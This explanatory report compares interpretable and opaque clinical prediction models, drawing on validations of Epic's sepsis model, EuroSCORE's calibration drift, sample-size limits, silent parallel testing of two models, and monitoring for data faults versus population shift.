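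Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested error detection more directly. They trained an additive model of bike rentals on too little data, so that its curves contained implausible patterns, such as more rentals in high winds. After practising with the curves and seeing the true answers, 42 people predicted new cases with an average error of 99 bikes, compared with 121 for the model. The participants correctly answered 48% of questions about what the model does (guessing would give 20%) and 33% of questions about where it goes wrong (guessing would give 17%). Adjusted for guessing, these scores are about 35% and 20%, so people found it harder to see where the model was wrong than what it did.

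Everyone in this preliminary study saw the curves, so the study doesn't show whether the curves helped. Participants may have beaten the model through practice and common sense about cycling.

*Neural Transparency* (2025), a study of people designing chatbots for emotional support, is a further reason for caution. It found that designers misjudged 11 of 15 personality traits their instructions would produce. Showing them predictions drawn from the model's internals raised their trust but did not change their behaviour in the way the researchers had expected.

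### Which shifts a reader can foresee

A reader can foresee trouble when a change affects a variable that the model uses and the reader knows what that variable means in both places. Other changes leave less to see, or nothing:

| Change at the new hospital | What reading a short additive model reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staff record heart rates that the old data coded as 0 | The wrong score and roughly the right one | Little |
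| Patients are older than any in the training data | The score they will get | Their actual risk |
| Familiar values occur in new combinations | Whether the model simply adds their effects | Whether the effects really add up |
| Doctors withhold care because of a low prediction, as with asthma | The direction of the error, if the reader knows the usual care | The size of the error |
| The death rate doubles through label shift | Nothing about the new rate | How far to raise the predicted risks |
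| A new treatment helps patients with the same charts | Nothing about the treatment | Which predictions are now wrong, and by how much |

A doctor who knows about the new treatment can guess, without reading either model, that both the interpretable model and the boosted trees will predict risks that are too high.

The heart centre's staff should still read the scorecard before they test it. They may find a variable that Boston recorded differently, or a group of patients whose outcomes they should check first. If they find nothing wrong, they have ruled out some recording problems and implausible rules, but not a concept shift caused by something the charts leave out. Either way, they won't know the target difference, because a fault they find in the scorecard may be as bad or worse in the trees.

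## Making the choice in high-stakes use

The heart centre still needs outcomes from its own patients to measure the target difference. In high-stakes uses, outcomes are often rare or late, and the predictions can change them.

### Obstacles to measuring the difference

If a complication affects 0.5% of patients, a test on 20,000 patients includes only 100 who have it. If a model flags 80 of them, its sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome for testing a single model. The 100 cases here just meet that rule, but they are too few to rank two models. If the models disagree on 20 of the 100 cases, the difference between their sensitivities has a margin of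 error of almost 9 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 1,900 cases, and so about 380,000 patients.

Large studies also tend to cover few places. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits but only four health systems, which gives four data points for estimating how results vary between systems.

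Some outcomes become known too late to guide the choice. A lender may learn of a default only months after making the loan. A developer can test a model of five-year survival only on patients treated at least five years ago, and care may have changed since.

Using a model can also change the outcomes by which analysts later judge it. Suppose the trees and the scorecard disagree on 100 of 1,000 patients. The trees predict death for all 100 and the scorecard predicts survival. With ordinary care, 60 would die, so the trees would lead by 2 percentage points in overall accuracy. Now suppose the hospital uses the trees, and staff respond to the warnings with extra care that saves half of those 60. The records then show 30 deaths and 70 survivors, and the scorecard appears to lead by 4 points.

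For sepsis, the bias can favour the model in use. The definition that Wong and colleagues used counts only patients whose doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so the patient may meet the definition partly because of the alert.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to more than half of American hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the company built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which has a simple form, but like COMPAS it is a black box mainly because the company keeps its details secret.

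*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The model sent alerts for 18% of stays, and about one alert in eight was correct. It still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), and it caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly with antibiotics.

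The change of hospital explains only part of the gap. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would reduce false positives. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases and leave the AUROC unchanged.

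A later study at the same hospital measured how much the timing matters. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, scored the model on 77,582 stays in three ways:

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
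| Only those before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. Because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, it could raise a patient's risk after a doctor had already suspected sepsis. Part of the drop in AUROC may also come from the model having fewer test results when it made earlier predictions. Whatever the cause, the model's AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing, on the predictions that could have given doctors new information.

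Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, retrains them on each hospital's own records, and follows an international definition called Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues ran both versions at their four health systems. For the alert figures, they set each model's threshold so that it caught 60% of cases:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Logistic regression with fixed weights | Boosted trees, retrained locally |
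| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Version 2 did better at every system. A hospital choosing between these two products can use that result directly, but it is weak evidence that trees generalise better than regression. Only version 2 was trained on local patients, and the test used the same definition of sepsis as its training. A logistic regression with the same advantages might have closed much of the gap. Version 2 was also sending the alerts while version 1 ran in the background, so any effect of alerts on the recorded outcomes would have favoured version 2. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

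Even the better version's performance varied widely between health systems. It did worst at the two systems that contributed only large referral hospitals, which had more sepsis and longer stays. Across nine hospitals, version 1 also did worse where patients had more sepsis, cancer and other conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A specialist heart centre should therefore be wary of relying on average performance at general hospitals.

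By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Readable scores that also failed

Surgeons can read every part of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery. Its developers built the first version in 1999 from 14,781 patients in eight European countries, and it simply adds up points for risk factors. A 2003 version uses logistic regression instead. Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE did on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland:

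| | Predicted deaths | Actual deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

By the end of the study period, EuroSCORE overstated the risk of death nearly threefold. Patients were getting older, which raised their scores, while surgery and anaesthesia were improving. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before. *Clinical performances of the EuroSCORE II* found the same problem at a single hospital, where 3.65% of patients died. The points version of EuroSCORE predicted 5.14% and the logistic version 6.60%. EuroSCORE II, which was introduced in 2012 as a replacement and based on patients in 43 countries, predicted 3.51%.

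EuroSCORE's points were easy to read, but they contained no information about better anaesthesia. The simplest correction, multiplying every patient's predicted odds of death by about a third, would have brought the average British prediction close to the observed death rate in 2011. This doesn't require a readable model either, since an analyst can do the same with the output of boosted trees.

Readable sepsis scores have also given very uneven results. *Prognostic Accuracy of qSOFA and SIRS for Mortality in the Emergency Department* pooled studies of qSOFA, a bedside score. Depending on the study, qSOFA flagged from 11% to 79% of the patients who later died, and the analysis attributes about 96% of that variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that fixed-rule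 scores performed worse in some departments of one hospital while machine-learning models were more consistent, although the researchers had developed one of those models themselves.

Van Calster and colleagues describe the fairest comparison in these sources. Researchers trained logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and other models to predict kidney injury, using the same 2003 records from American veterans' hospitals, and followed the models until 2012. All the models increasingly overestimated the risk, while their AUROCs stayed near 0.75.

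### A decision rule

The heart centre can turn its evidence into a choice as follows:

1. Set a minimum standard, such as doing better than the centre's current practice, and reject any model that misses it.
2. Choose the deciding measure and the smallest difference that matters, which is the accuracy the centre would give up for a readable model.
3. Estimate the target difference and its 95% interval from the most relevant data available.
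4. If the whole interval is above the smallest difference that matters, choose the opaque model. If the whole interval is below it, choose the readable one.
5. If the interval spans it, collect more data or decide on other grounds.

In the earlier example, the centre's doctors would give up 1 point of accuracy. It admits 1,500 patients a year, and the models disagree on 10% of them:

| Evidence | Trees' measured lead | 95% interval | Choice |
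|---|---|---|---|
| Six months at the centre | 3 points | 0.7 to 5.3 | Not settled |
| One year at the centre | 3 points | 1.4 to 4.6 | Trees |
| One year at the centre | −1 point | −2.6 to 0.6 | Scorecard |
| Five other hospitals | 2 points | −7 to 11 | Not settled |

The last interval, repeated from earlier, is for a new hospital similar to the five tested. It is much too wide to show that the models perform equally well, so a centre with this evidence can't tell whether Rudin's rule against black boxes applies.

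The centre should decide in advance when it will check the results. If it checks every month and stops as soon as one model appears better, it will pick the wrong model more often than a 95% confidence level implies.

### Defaults when the data do not decide

*The Allure of Simplicity* argues for models that are interpretable by design, because doctors need to know when to overrule a prediction, and that is hard if they can't tell whether the model's reasons make medical sense. An interpretable model may also let people spot inputs that won't predict well elsewhere. The paper cites a study of networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays, many of which relied on text markers, image edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. It also disputes the comparison between opaque models and drugs whose mechanism is unknown, because a drug's tested effects carry over to new patients more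 reliably than a model's performance does.

That defence has limits. The paper says transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. It also doubts that very simple models are feasible for many clinical uses. It mainly favours neural networks with readable components, such as one for analysing mammograms. A scorecard for intensive care is an easier case, because its inputs are already meaningful measurements.

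Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* for judging models by their behaviour. He claims that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for deciding whether to trust it, and that interpretability is neither. He points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that people with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first, then gradually stop worrying. He also argues that a weak transparent model can deserve less trust than a strong black box.

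The heart centre can run a model whenever it likes, but it needs outcomes to find out which predictions are right. Pacemaker patients get that feedback within seconds, whereas a hospital may need to record deaths for a year. Shen accepts that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed and help when people can't fully specify what they want from a model. Data are often scarce and goals hard to specify fully in cases where the interval doesn't settle which model to choose.

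The two defaults conflict only when the opaque model is better tested. If the scorecard has been tested at many American hospitals and the trees only in Boston, both defaults lead to the scorecard. But if the trees have done well at ten heart centres and the scorecard has been tested only in Boston, the trees are the safer choice, because staff can't learn how treatment differs at the new centre by reading the scorecard. When the evidence for both is equally thin, the readable model is the better default, since staff can at least check its variables and rules.

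### Counting the reviewers' corrections

A hospital may care more about the final decisions of its staff than about the raw predictions. Suppose the readable model is wrong on 10% of patients and the opaque model on 9%. Reviewers catch and correct 20% of the readable model's errors but only 10% of the opaque model's:

readable: 10% × (1 − 0.20) = 8.0%

opaque: 9% × (1 − 0.10) = 8.1%

The readable model's final error rate is now a tenth of a percentage point lower than the opaque model's. But reviewers can also overrule correct predictions. If they overrule just one in 500 of the readable model's correct predictions and none of the opaque model's, the readable model's final error rate rises to about 8.2%, which is again higher than the opaque model's.

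The result also depends on catch rates that nobody is likely to know precisely enough. With the opaque model's figures fixed, and ignoring wrong corrections, the readable model is the better choice only if reviewers catch more than 19% of its errors. A hospital would need about 6,000 errors, or 60,000 reviewed patients, to confirm that a measured rate of 20% is above 19%. It can't rely on rates from other settings either, because in the apartment-price experiments people who saw a model's weights sometimes caught fewer errors.

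A trial at the hospital would provide better evidence. Staff would be randomly assigned to see one of the models while reviewing real cases under normal time pressure, and the hospital would compare their final decisions with the outcomes. This would capture the wrong corrections staff make as well as the right ones. A trial with 1,000 patients per model could detect a large difference in final error rates, but not a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

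### Running both models silently

Before choosing a model, the hospital can run both on live patient data and hide the predictions from staff, so that neither model can influence treatment or the recorded outcomes. Unlike a test on old records, this silent run also includes the delays and missing values that would occur in use.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's model against three definitions of sepsis at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They trained it on about 250,000 local visits from 2023. For more than five months in 2024, it scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, covering 198,494 visits. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition behind a federal quality measure, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Only the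 definition changed, not the predictions, so a hospital has to choose its definition before it compares two models.

That study tested only one model. For the heart centre's choice, a silent run would work like this:

1. Freeze both models, and record their version numbers.
2. Run both on the same data at the same moments, and store every input and prediction.
3. Have experts label the cases on which the models disagree, without telling them which model predicted what.
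4. Label a random sample of the agreements too, to estimate each model's overall accuracy and calibration.
5. Apply the decision rule on the dates fixed in advance.

Steps 3 and 4 are for outcomes such as sepsis, where an expert may need to study the chart, and aren't needed for deaths.

Silent running, in which the model makes predictions that staff don't see, has to come first because it becomes difficult once staff depend on the model. Wong and colleagues call a silent test of both Epic versions the ideal design, but they couldn't do one because their hospitals already relied on the alerts. A silent run can't show whether acting on the predictions helps patients. To find that out, the hospital would need to compare wards or periods with and without the predictions on display, ideally in random order.

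### Monitoring and fallback rules

After launch, the simplest check is to compare predicted and actual deaths. At the heart centre, a well-calibrated model would predict about 20 deaths among 125 patients in a month, and chance alone could put the actual number anywhere from 12 to 28. If the true death rate rose from 16% to 20%, the monthly total would rise to about 25, still within that range. The excess would typically take about three months to stand out.

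The disagreement rate gives an earlier warning because it can be calculated before outcomes are known. If the centre keeps running the model it didn't choose in the background and disagreements jump from 10% to 20% of patients, something has changed that affects at least one model's predictions. But the rate can't show which model is now wrong, and it may not change if both fail in the same way.

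A change in the inputs can mean that the patients are different or that the data are faulty. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because the software failed to match users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case the users haven't changed.

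The team simulated both problems and estimated the model's F1 score without using current outcomes. Importance weighting treats the change as a new mix of users. Optimal transport, as used here, pairs each current record with a labelled earlier one and keeps the earlier outcome, which suits a recording fault. These are the average errors in the estimated score:

| What really changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
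|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching failed for half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked for one cause and did harm with the other. When both causes were present, assuming no change beat either method. Leest and colleagues instead use the data system's logs to find out which faults occurred, then reproduce those faults on older records with known outcomes. They combine this with an adjustment for the new population to estimate current performance and how much a repair would help. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. The method depends on logs that record the fault, so a hospital whose system replaces missing blood results with normal values without logging it would first have to fix that.

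The two causes also need different responses. A fault calls for a repair, whereas a new population may call for recalibration or retraining. Retraining on faulty data would build the fault into the model. The centre can write its responses down before launch, for example:

| Warning | First check | Until the cause is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Blood results stop arriving or jump suddenly | The data system | Use the other model if its inputs are intact, otherwise usual care |
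| The disagreement rate doubles | The data system, then the mix of patients | A senior doctor reviews each disagreement |
| Deaths stay outside the expected range for three months | How staff record deaths, then treatment changes | Hide the predicted risks and recalibrate |

Some patients need a fallback even when the model is working normally. Epic advises against relying on version 2's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the hospital needs another way to find them.

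A scorecard is a practical fallback for boosted trees because staff can add up its 15 values by hand if the computers fail. It still needs its own current evidence. Running it in the background provides recent results, but once doctors act on the trees' warnings, those results will include patients whose deaths the warnings helped prevent.
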